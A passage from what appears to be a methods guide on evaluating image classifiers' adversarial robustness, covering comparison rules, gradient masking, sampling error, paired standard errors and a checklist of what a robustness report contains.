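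The rule compares two estimates, so it doesn't prove which model is more robust. Suppose the estimates at some budget are 50% for the candidate and 55% for the current defence, but an attack outside the ensemble would reduce the current defence to 45% and leave the candidate at 50%. The rule would then reject the more robust model. Proving that the current defence is more robust would require a lower bound on its robust accuracy, such as its verified accuracy, that is higher than the candidate's estimate.

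A gap of 30 points makes such a mistake unlikely if both models have useful gradients. But if the current defence masks its gradients, the rule would repeatedly reject candidates that don't mask theirs. The team should therefore test the current defence with gradient-free and adaptive attacks before using it as the standard.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a candidate whose area at 4,000 queries is already much smaller, but that candidate could still do better at the budgets the team cares about.

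Testing on fewer images is a riskier shortcut because a small sample can make a model look worse than it is. Brendel and colleagues planned to screen competition entries on 10 images, keep the better half, screen those on 20, and so on. This procedure can drop an entry that a full test would have favoured.

### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of all the images a model might meet, so a different sample would give a somewhat different curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they apply equally to images. If a share p of n images survives, the standard error of that share is

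√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images, 0.5 points with 10,000 and 16 points with the 10 images of the first screening round. A 95% confidence interval is ±1.96 standard errors, so the result with 1,000 images is 50% ± 3.1 points. This interval only accounts for error from the choice of images. A weak attack also causes robustness to be overestimated, and using more images doesn't reduce that error.

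For two models tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.2 points if both accuracies are near 50% on 1,000 images each. Testing both models on the same images usually gives a smaller standard error. In that case, only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference.

Suppose model A withstands the attack on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 500. If only A withstands it on 40 images and only B on 20, their results differ on 60 images, and the standard error of the two-point gap is about √60 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 points. The gap is then 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. If their results differ on 300 images, with only A withstanding the attack on 160 and only B on 140, the standard error is 1.7 points. The same gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance.

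Image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compared the agreement between 2,145 pairs of models with the agreement expected if their mistakes were independent. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), ImageNet models agreed on about 25 percentage points more images than expected. Two models with 75% accuracy would disagree on 37.5% of images if their mistakes were independent, but on only about 12.5% with this extra agreement. On 1,000 images, this reduces the standard error of their difference in accuracy from 1.9 percentage points to 1.1. These figures are for unaltered images, and agreement under attack may be higher or lower. An evaluator who has both models' lists of distances can count the disagreements at any budget.

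By this standard, C6's deficit of 1.2 points at 8/255 could be chance. It amounts to 12 images in 1,000, and if C6 and the leading model disagree on 100 images, the standard error is about one point. The same method gives the standard error for a difference in area. The evaluator subtracts one model's distance from the other's on each image, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. If an index is published without its standard error, readers can't tell whether a model's lead is due to chance.

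When two models have nearly equal curves, each probably has higher robust accuracy at some budgets, so a researcher who picks budgets after seeing the curves could favour either model. Researchers should therefore fix the budgets for a comparison before running the attacks.

### What to report

A report that lets other people check and reuse a curve contains:

- The norm, the scale of the colour values and, for ℓ0, whether the count is of pixels or of single colour values.
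- The number of test images and which ones they are, with the model's clean accuracy on them.
- Every attack, with the version of its code and all its settings. Carlini and colleagues also ask how the evaluator chose the settings, since that shows how far the attacks were adapted to the defence.
- The queries per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately and any tuning listed on its own.
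- The smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Mislabelled images enter as zero, and failures stay marked as failures instead of becoming large numbers. From this list, readers can compute the median, the area up to any limit and the error of a paired comparison.
- The curve, drawn until it reaches zero, with the standard error at a few budgets. If the attacks stop at a maximum distance, the report states that distance.
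- An AutoAttack result at the conventional budget, on the same images. This figure connects the curve to the public leaderboard of Croce and colleagues. If it is lower than the curve at that budget, the curve is too high there. For older defences in the comparison, the right figure is the lowest that anyone has since established: a defence that claimed 99% and later fell to 80% counts as 80%.
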